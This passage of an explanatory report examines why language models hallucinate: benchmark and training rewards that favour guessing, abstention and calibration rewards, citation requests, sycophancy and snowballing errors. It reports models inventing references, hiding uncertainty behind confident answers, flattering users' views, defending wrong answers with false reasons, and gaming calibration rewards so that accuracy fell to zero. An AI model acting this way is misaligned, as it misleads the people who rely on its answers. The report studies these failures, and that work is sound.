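Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which is that a model may have stored a fact but be unable to use it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing detail and having it supply the rest. They then checked whether it could use the fact by asking ordinary questions, in different wordings and in both directions. A model might know that Oasis played their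 first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested, but they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without first working through intermediate steps, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking. In the leading models, storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25. With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

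The test makes storage look easier than recall, because a model passed on storage by getting either of two prompts right but passed on recall only by getting all four questions right. But the rules were the same for popular and obscure facts, so they don't easily explain why recall fell so much further for the obscure ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they tested different kinds of obscure facts. Every fact that Calderon and colleagues used appears in Wikipedia, which developers almost always include in the training text. Many of Li's hardest questions are about researchers with a handful of citations, who are unlikely to have a Wikipedia page. A large recent model has probably stored most of what an encyclopedia contains, though it sometimes needs a good cue to recall it. It may have stored nothing about less documented subjects. Both papers date from the first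 half of 2026, so neither covers the newest models. So far, larger models have known more about obscure subjects, but gaps remain, and users can't see where they are in a given model.

### Missing facts and poor judgement

When a chatbot makes an error in a specialist field, it may lack a fact rather than an understanding of the field. OpenAI's researchers separate errors caused by arbitrary facts from errors caused by a poor model, and they use letter counting as an example of the second. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the question contained all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

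The reply about Ellery could go wrong in either way. If the model has never seen the two translations, it has nothing to compare. If a user pastes in both versions and the original, and the model still praises the metre of a passage that has none, its judgement is at fault. Supplying the missing material is therefore a reasonable way to tell the two apart, but none of these studies did that to test specialist judgement. They checked whether references exist, whether their details are right and whether models can answer factual questions. That is good evidence that sparse text leads to factual errors, but almost no evidence about how well models weigh arguments in a specialist field.

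Sparse training text can also produce what looks like poor judgement. Suppose critics who compare the two translations favour Ellery's 60 to 40, and the training text happens to include three of them. The chance that all three agree is 28 per cent (0.6³ + 0.4³). With 20 critics, the chance is about one in 27,000. The training text on a well-documented subject therefore almost certainly includes both sides of a dispute, even if post-training later narrows the model's answers. On a niche subject, the model may call Ellery's version the best because no critic in its training text disagreed.

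## Why training favours an answer over "I don't know"

A chatbot that has no information about the two translations could say "I know of no study that compares them." That sentence is no harder to write than an invented reference, and developers can teach a model to write it during post-training. In the paper that contains the bound on pretraining errors, OpenAI's researchers argue that developers mostly teach models to guess instead, because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

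### Marks for a lucky guess

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Even guessing a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

OpenAI's researchers prove that abstaining is never the best response to a test marked this way, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. They call the proof trivial, and the argument depends on how many tests use such marking. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use it and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions may still lead it to score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer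 that contains hallucinations.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 8 right. The second scores 68 to the first's 60, although it has given 32 false answers and the first has given none. A developer who chooses by score will choose the model that guesses.

Tests for hallucination already exist, but OpenAI's researchers doubt that adding more will help much, because a model that stops guessing scores lower on nearly every other test. By contrast, a developer can stop a model from starting every reply with "Certainly" by adding one test, since dropping the word doesn't lower its other scores. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

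This argument is weakest where it moves from tests to training. A benchmark changes a model only if developers let its scores influence training, and the paper doesn't measure how much they do. Developers probably don't ignore the scores they advertise, but the argument is stronger when right-or-wrong marking is itself the training reward, as it often is for reasoning models.

### What a penalty changes

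OpenAI's researchers propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which doesn't match its own formula.) A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, where it earned 0.6 before. Here is the same guess at four thresholds:

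| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Average score from answering when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the questions of the mainstream tests. If the threshold is hidden, a model that guesses readily scores best under a light penalty and a cautious one scores best under a heavy penalty, so neither is better overall. If the threshold is stated, one model can score best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

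An instruction alone may not do much if training hasn't rewarded following it. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and clearly told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. This was one question put to one model from 2025.

Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude, as the paper acknowledges. It leaves no place for a hedge, a useful partial answer or a question back to the user. It works even worse for contested claims. If a test's answer key lists Ellery's translation as the most faithful, the reply "critics disagree" scores zero under right-or-wrong marking, and if wrong answers are penalised, it counts as an abstention at best. Tests with one permitted answer may therefore teach models to give verdicts in general.

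### What raters prefer

Preference training can produce flat verdicts more directly. The formula for the odds of view A against view B also applies to confident and hesitant versions of the same reply. If the two versions start out equally likely and the confident one's reward is higher by β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, the trained model gives the confident version 73 per cent of the time. If the difference in reward is twice as large, it does so 88 per cent of the time.

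There is some evidence that raters and reward models have this preference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the human comparisons that developers use in post-training and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured replies that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. The second result probably matters more, because a reward model does most of the scoring during training. Both studies concern systems from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how the problem arose than of how large it is now.

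Developers also use language models as judges. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which draws on earlier work, these judges tend to favour longer answers even when those answers contain errors, and often accept fluent falsehoods as correct. An invented study would therefore improve an answer's rating, because it makes the answer longer and sounds right.

The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues remains the most direct evidence that rewarding satisfaction can cause false claims, because they changed the training themselves. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, but the match was much worse after post-training. This suggests that post-training contributes to the problem, but the comparison can't separate the effect of human preferences from the rest of the process.

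However, OpenAI's researchers cite studies in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The two sets of findings are compatible if raters mark down the errors they recognise. Most raters know that the moon landings happened, but very few would know without checking that no journal printed a line-by-line comparison of a Portuguese poet's translators. If so, preference training would help most with popular falsehoods and do the most harm on niche subjects.

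The example answers used in post-training can also lead a model to hallucinate. In a 2024 experiment described by OpenAI's researchers, Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on facts that were new to it first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. One possible reason for the increase is that such examples teach the model to state things that its earlier training doesn't support.

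### Training on problems that always have an answer

Developers teach models to reason through hard problems mainly by training them on questions whose answers a program can check, such as sums. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same question and the program scores them. Training then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

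In this invented example, a model writes eight replies to one problem. Two are right, five are wrong and one says "I don't know". The table leaves out a scaling step that some versions of the method include.

| Reply | Score above or below average, if only right answers earn a point | The same, if errors also lose a point |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +1.375 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.375 |

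Under the usual marking, training discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If wrong answers lose a point, training encourages "I don't know" instead. The argument is the same as for grading, except that in training the marks change the model directly, without a developer having to look at a leaderboard.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no good direct answer, for instance because they left out necessary information or rested on a false premise. Training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, where these models are strongest. Using a larger model made very little difference, but a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) helped.

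*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found something similar with unanswerable mathematics problems, on which this kind of training cut refusals by more than 80 per cent. When the researchers made 10 per cent of the training problems unanswerable, the models recovered much of their ability to decline, with little loss of performance on solvable problems. So step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop in refusals. If a model is trained only on solvable problems, nothing in that training teaches it that some aren't. Reasoning may still do some harm of its own, since Liang and colleagues found that prompting models to think step by step increased empty rhetoric and statements that were true but misleading.

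### Paying a model to hold back

If right-or-wrong marking causes guessing, a different reward should reduce it. TruthRL, a method from 2025, uses the scores in the last column of the table, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Its developers reported substantially fewer hallucinations than with right-or-wrong rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes another method, Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each size of penalty. With a penalty of λ, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50 per cent for TruthRL, where λ is 1.

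A model that learns to abstain loses *coverage*, the share of questions it answers at all. Some loss is intended, but a developer would want to choose how much. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tested whether that is possible by training separate models with five different rewards for abstaining, while keeping right answers at +1 and errors at −1. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering should earn more on average than abstaining when p, the probability of being right, is above (1 + r)/2. The middle column of the table shows this threshold for each reward.

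| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering should pay | What the trained models did |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | Answered nearly everything |
| −0.9 | 5% | Answered far fewer questions |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | Stayed in a narrow range of lower coverage |
| −0.5 | 25% | Stayed in the same range |
| 0 | 50% | Stayed in the same range |

At a reward of −0.9, a model that followed the arithmetic would give up only on questions where it had less than a one in 20 chance of answering correctly. The real models abruptly gave up on many more, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect. These results are good evidence that the reward influences guessing, since a change of a tenth of a point sharply changed the models' behaviour, but they are poor evidence that training produces the threshold the formula predicts.

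*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that tuning the abstention reward gives "direct and effective control" over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as control. Both results suggest that a developer can use the reward to make a reckless model cautious, but the sudden drop could make it hard to set a precise answer rate, such as 80 per cent of questions instead of 60.

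One likely reason for sudden drops is that "I don't know" works for every question, so a model can learn to say it everywhere much faster than it can learn thousands of separate answers. If all eight replies in a group abstain, they all get the same score. Subtracting the group's average then leaves zero for each reply, so the scores give the model no incentive to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) deals with this kind of collapse.

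Training can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if the model never writes it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports this problem in a set-up that applied a fixed penalty to every answer. When all the replies in a group were answers, they all received the same penalty, so subtracting the group's average cancelled it out. The training results were inconclusive. The paper attributes this partly to the cancelled penalty and doesn't treat the results as proof that the approach can't work.

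A separate program that decided which of the model's answers to show worked better in that paper. On a set of trivia questions, the program let through more answers while lowering the share of errors among them. It filters the model's output without changing the model itself. This suits short factual answers, but a long reply about a poet that includes one invented study would be harder to filter.

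*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains one model to follow a stated confidence target, much as OpenAI's researchers proposed for tests. The paper reports fine control over the target and little loss of general ability. If the method also works in commercial systems, a hospital and a pub quiz could use the same model with different targets.

### Rewarding an honest number

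A model could also give its best answer together with a confidence, so that the reader decides whether to rely on it. RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), trains models to do this. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

The second term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for bad forecasts. A model that is right with probability p minimises its average penalty by stating a confidence q equal to p. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the reward favours both accuracy and confidence that matches it. Damani and colleagues reported that this reward greatly improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, while ordinary right-or-wrong training made calibration worse.

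Keeping the first term is important. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested the Brier score and log loss, another standard forecasting penalty, each on its own. Before this training, the model answered 9.3 per cent of questions correctly, and its stated confidence was off by 51 percentage points on average. Training with the Brier score alone reduced that gap to about 5 points, but accuracy fell to zero. Log loss alone reduced the gap to half a point, but accuracy also fell to zero.

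The models had learned to score well without knowing anything, because a reply that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, counts as a perfect forecast. When the reward combined log loss with credit for being right, accuracy rose to 18.1 per cent and the gap fell to 15 points. Calibration figures alone can therefore be very misleading, and a developer who advertises them should also report how many questions the model got right.

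### Whether the model knows what it doesn't know

To learn from rewards when to abstain, a model may need some internal way to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. The work on internal probabilities and known-name features suggests that models often have one. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that the confidence models state when asked also reflects this distinction. They gave trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 95 per cent of the time, so changed scoring would have a useful signal to work with.

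The signal is worst for errors that the model makes consistently. When Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight recurred in all three extra replies. Penalties can still discourage such an error if the training questions cover that fact, but they can't do much about a confident misconception that nobody has tested.

Confidence also depended on how the question about it was worded. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded that question without changing its meaning, confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4 and 9 per cent of answers. A chatbot set to abstain below 80 per cent would have shown or withheld those answers depending on the wording. The test covered only 99 questions, and both models got more than 90 per cent of them right, so it provides little evidence about niche subjects,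 where a good confidence signal matters most.

Faulty marking is another difficulty. Meyer and colleagues first marked answers by matching them against a list, which gave DeepSeek 86 per cent and Claude 88. When they checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, the scores rose to about 91 and 92. The matching had marked "Hazell" wrong because the list had "James Hazell". Under right-or-wrong marking, such a mistake lowers a model's score by one point. With a threshold of 0.75 it lowers the score by four, and in training it would teach the model not to answer a question it can answer correctly.

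### Where the newest models stand

The most useful current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Its AA-Omniscience test had about 6,000 questions when it was released in November 2025, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, the same as TruthRL's reward. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

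In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy from its test. On the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, answering 68 per cent of all questions correctly. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among replies that weren't fully right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11.

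These figures imply that, out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and about 22 wrong. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon, another of the leaders, gets about 59 right and fewer than 5 wrong, and abstains or gives a partial answer on the rest. Which model scores better depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

| Points lost for an error | Gemini 4 Carbon, approximate score | Claude Fable 5.1, approximate score |
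|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 (the actual test) | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

The table assumes that both models would answer in the same way whatever the penalty. That may be unfair to Fable 5.1, if it would answer fewer questions when told that each error would lose it nine points. But the table does show how much right-or-wrong marking leaves out. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 wins comfortably, and its score doesn't show the 22 false answers.

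A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model either, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three overall, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Developers' own reports show the same trade-off. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1, tested without access to outside sources, abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. This is consistent with the large number of wrong answers from Fable 5.1, since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model was unsure of an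 answer but gave it confidently, so readers couldn't see the doubt.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucination on cases that users had flagged. These cases are closer to everyday use than a quiz, but they include only errors that somebody noticed, so an invented study that convinced its reader would be missing from the sample. The results also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the two companies use different questions.

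The figures from Artificial Analysis don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Most readers can't use the leading model yet. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google is offering it first to people who defend computer systems against attack.

Developers may not want their products to abstain more. Gemini 4 Carbon declines or only partly answers more than a third of these questions, and although they are much harder than what people usually ask, a customer may well switch to a chatbot that always answers. People also trust confident wording more, so a chatbot that guesses can seem better until someone checks its answers. Tom's Hardware suggests that a low hallucination score could be a selling point with governments and institutions. This is plausible, because an organisation that has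 to withdraw a report over false references has seen the harm guessing can do, while someone asking about a poet out of personal interest may never discover the error.

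## How requests and conversations draw out invented support

Training affects how readily a model guesses, but what it invents also depends on what the user types. Asking for three studies that compare translations of a Portuguese poet implies that a good reply contains three studies. If there are none, the model has to disappoint the user by saying so or make them up.

### Asking for sources

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models about 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and none could search the web. A program extracted 69,557 citations from the replies, looked for each one in three scholarly databases, and could not confirm 41.7 per cent of them. The unconfirmed share ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

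Many of these unconfirmed citations were real. The program scored each citation out of 100 for how closely its title, authors and year matched a real record, and counted it as confirmed only if it scored at least 80. Another model searched the web for 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Accepting citations with those scores lowers the range to between 9.3 and 23.8 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the unconfirmed citations resembled nothing in the databases, as one would expect if models assemble references largely from parts of real ones.

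Naser also had the models explain the same topics without references. None of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation, and he concludes that hallucinated citations are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". But the instructions told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows only that they follow that instruction. A better control would leave the model free to cite or not. For these replies, the program also counted a citation only if it had at least two of three things: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. The invented study in the Ellery reply, "a 2009 study in a comparative literature journal", has none of these, so it would not have counted.

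The request probably gives the model an occasion to invent something, and the model's knowledge and training probably determine how often it does. The ten models received the same requests, yet the worst failed more than twice as often as the best on the more lenient count. On the stricter count, the failure rate was 26.6 per cent when the subject was AI and 50.1 per cent when it was structural engineering. The model and the subject would not make such a difference if the wording alone caused the failures, so even a perfect control would not show that the request is the whole cause.

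Naser's request also told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, so a model that knew of only five had to break one of these rules. The two GPT-5 models gave at most about half as many citations as the others and had the lowest failure rates on the stricter count. Naser suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when confident.

### Asking for recent sources

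Models did worse when Naser asked for recent advances than when he asked for the most influential papers on a topic. The paper reports failure rates of 74.1 per cent for recent advances and 55.0 per cent for influential papers. Both are higher than the overall rate of 41.7 per cent, which also includes replies in which the models chose five papers from a supplied list of real ones. The two higher rates probably cover only citations that models wrote from memory, although the paper doesn't say so. If so, the rates for individual models understate how often they fail when citing from memory. The finding that models do worse on recent work is more secure, because all ten did, by between 12 and 24 percentage points.

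In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tested the effect of a date limit more directly. They gave four older models 144 questions and varied the instructions. The table shows the percentage of references that closely matched a real record.

| Model | Plain request | Survey of the field | Strict date limit | Both, plus a ban on claiming to remember training documents |
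|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 47.5 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 20.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

When the request set a date limit, nearly all the references had a year in the right range, but far fewer matched a real paper. A model can write "2023" without drawing on a real paper from that year. The ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, so some of the papers that fit the request were probably published too late to be in the models' training data.

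Some of the remaining references were real. The program left between 36 and 61 per cent unresolved, and when the team checked 35 of these by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, but could not settle the other 15. Asking for more references isn't always harmful. The survey request asked for eight instead of five, and Claude Sonnet did better with it, perhaps because a broad survey let it choose papers it could cite accurately.

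### Trading one failure for the other

Users who stop asking for references to avoid false ones may get more unsupported claims instead. For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation rules went with a higher rate of invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often produced claims without support. With only 36 documents from four systems, this is weak evidence about the size of either effect.

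Still, the pattern makes sense, and it links the two failures this report began with. Suppose a model has seen nothing that compares Ellery's translation with her rival's. If the reader asks for a source, the model may invent a study to support its verdict. If the reader doesn't, it may write that Ellery's version is "widely regarded" as the best. The model has no evidence in either case, and the request affects whether it invents a reference or states an opinion as fact.

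A better request allows the answer "none", for example "Do you know of any study that compares these translations? If not, say so." This seems worth doing, but it does not always work. Naser's instruction to cite only papers the model was confident about did not stop the false citations, and DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai after being told to answer only if it knew.

Repeating the request may help more. In Naser's audit, 88.9 per cent of citations that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real paper, compared with 28.6 per cent of those it gave only once. If these figures include the replies in which the model chose from a supplied list, they overstate the benefit, because papers from the list would be both real and likely to recur.

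### Questions that assume their answer

A request can also invite invention by assuming something is true. "Why do critics consider Ellery's translation the most faithful?" assumes that they do. When a question like this appears as an article heading or in a list of common questions, an explanation usually follows, because the writer already believed the premise. A model trained to continue text is therefore likely to start explaining. "Which study proved that Ellery's is the most faithful?" is worse because it also asks for a source. If no such study exists, the model can answer truthfully only by rejecting the premise.

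Post-training can also make models sycophantic. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises the early research. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models tended to adopt the user's stated views, more so in larger models and after more training on human feedback. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found the same tendency across commercial assistants and traced it partly to human raters' preference for agreement. Wei and colleagues found that models would agree with plainly false sums, and that training on simple artificial examples reduced this. Another team found that just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, as *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes.

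Later research has examined which part of the user's message influences the reply. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic after statements than after questions, especially when the user wrote in the first person. *Not One Belief* measured the effect of the user's disagreement separately from that of the answer the user proposed. For short factual questions, the proposed answer had almost all of the effect. So if a user writes "I think you're wrong, it came out in 1987", the date affects the reply more than the disagreement does.

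In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) showed seven models 2,000 true statements. The user claimed to know that the statement was correct, claimed to know it was incorrect, or admitted not knowing. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by more than 35 per cent when the user said the statement was correct and fell by nearly 30 per cent when the user said it was incorrect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, as its accuracy rose in both cases.

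Some deference is sensible, because a user who claims to know something may well know it. That should lead models to defer mostly on statements they had misjudged, but most of them held to their mistaken judgements more firmly than to their correct ones. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to people who are most confident where they know least, but their test can't establish that. Every statement was true, so a model's correct judgements were all "true" and its mistakes were all "false". The models may just have been slower to abandon a "false" verdict than a "true" one. All seven models are also old by now.

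### Supporting a view on request

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that state an opinion with prompts that openly ask for a defense of it. The prompts covered ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and ended with a yes-or-no question. Some also asked for reasons and evidence for or against the user's view.

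Each prompt had a counterpart that pushed the other way, so a model that ignored the push would agree with it exactly 50 per cent of the time. When the user only stated a belief, the six models' answers matched it in 47.3 to 56.5 per cent of replies, close to no effect. When the user asked for support or a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instruction in 58.6 per cent of replies and Gemini 3 Pro in 83.6 per cent. On whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, the average was 75 per cent, so the instruction changed the answer roughly half the time. Giving the models more room to reason made no difference.

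The explanations are more revealing than the answers. Some models denied that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees by citing spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where they don't. That is true but irrelevant to someone who means an ordinary triangle. On the opinion topics, the models tended to give only the arguments for their answer. A one-sided case can consist entirely of true statements, so checking each one would not reveal the problem.

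The models may not have been wrong to follow such an instruction. A student preparing for a debate has good reason to ask for one side, and these prompts required a "yes" or "no", which left little room for balance. The fault was presenting the case as a verdict. A model could meet the request by writing "Here is the best case for Ellery's version", which doesn't imply that Ellery's version is correct.

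### A correction the reader may not notice

The way a user words a request can lead a model to miss an error it could have recognised. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for related academic papers.

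Most models objected less often to the requests for material than to the direct question. They objected to the error in 65.3 per cent of their replies to the students and professors. They were also less likely to object when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. The study shows that a model that would object to a claim when asked about it directly may not object when asked for evidence. It did not check whether the recommended papers existed, so it does not show how often models invent that evidence.

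When models did object, they often softened the objection. Of the replies to these requests, 29.4 per cent mixed an objection with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1 per cent. The replies averaged nearly 47 lines, and the objection typically took up two or three. In an experiment, 300 people rated false statements before and after seeing a reply. Even after a reply that explicitly called the statement false, fewer than half of the ratings by English and German speakers (46.7 and 43.8 per cent) marked it as inaccurate. After an indirect objection, the figure was below 29 per cent for both groups. Only replies that combined agreement with an indirect objection reliably corrected the Chinese speakers, so there may be no single best wording.

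One simple remedy was to start each reply with "Wait a minute" and have the model continue. Models then objected more often, and some did so as often as when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. The remedy also made models object to some true statements, so developers would need to test it carefully before using it everywhere.

Chatbots can invent more when the user's message contains an invented source. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues found that three models hallucinated noticeably more about false claims when those claims came with misleading citations. GPT-4o-mini was the most affected. A person who pastes in a chatbot's made-up reference and asks for more like it may therefore get more invented references.

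### Defending an answer already given

A model's own words affect its later ones in much the same way, because each new token depends on the text before it. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a 55 per cent chance and "No" a 45 per cent chance, and the program happens to pick "Yes". Most explanations that begin with "Yes" go on to support it, so the next sentence will probably give a reason for "Yes". The reader sees an answer with reasons and no sign that the choice was nearly even.

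In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this *hallucination snowballing* and tested it on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions usually take several steps to work out, but the models answered "Yes" or "No" in the first token more than 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.87 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6 per cent.

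After a wrong answer, the models gave false reasons. GPT-4 claimed that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said that it was not. ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain why the models made those claims.

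These figures may partly reflect a bias towards one answer. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would do very badly, and both models scored below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The follow-up questions had a similar weakness. The correct reply was always that the claim was false, so a model that was too ready to say "No" would have seemed good at spotting its mistakes. A readiness to say "No" can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same models had first wrongly answered "Yes" to the questions about senators and flights.

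Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10 per cent for primes and 30 per cent for flights. This supports the idea that committing too early caused many of the mistakes. But in about 95 per cent of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. A mistake in an early step could lead to further false claims, just as a hasty "Yes" could.

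*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing and false premises to the same mechanism, in which words already in the conversation strengthen the model's association with a wrong answer. The two can also combine. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) had a simulated user insist on a false answer until the model accepted it, then asked the original question again. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, answered 16 of 46 questions correctly when it was given the whole conversation, and 42 when the earlier conversation contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement.

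The other models the researchers tested this way showed no reliable difference. Even for Llama, the false claim seems to be only part of the explanation. When the researchers removed the user's insistence but kept the model's own first answer, which was correct, Llama got just 23 right. The final question included an instruction to disregard any earlier claims, and Llama may have applied that to its own answer.

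### Snowballing in models that reason first

Many current chatbots reason at length before they reply, so they no longer have to commit to an answer in the first word, but they can still settle on one early in their reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. While reasoning about when a researcher received an honour, the model started with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and became "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong. This is only one example, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped leading models recall many facts they had stored. Reasoning probably helps when the model has stored the fact and does more harm when it hasn't.

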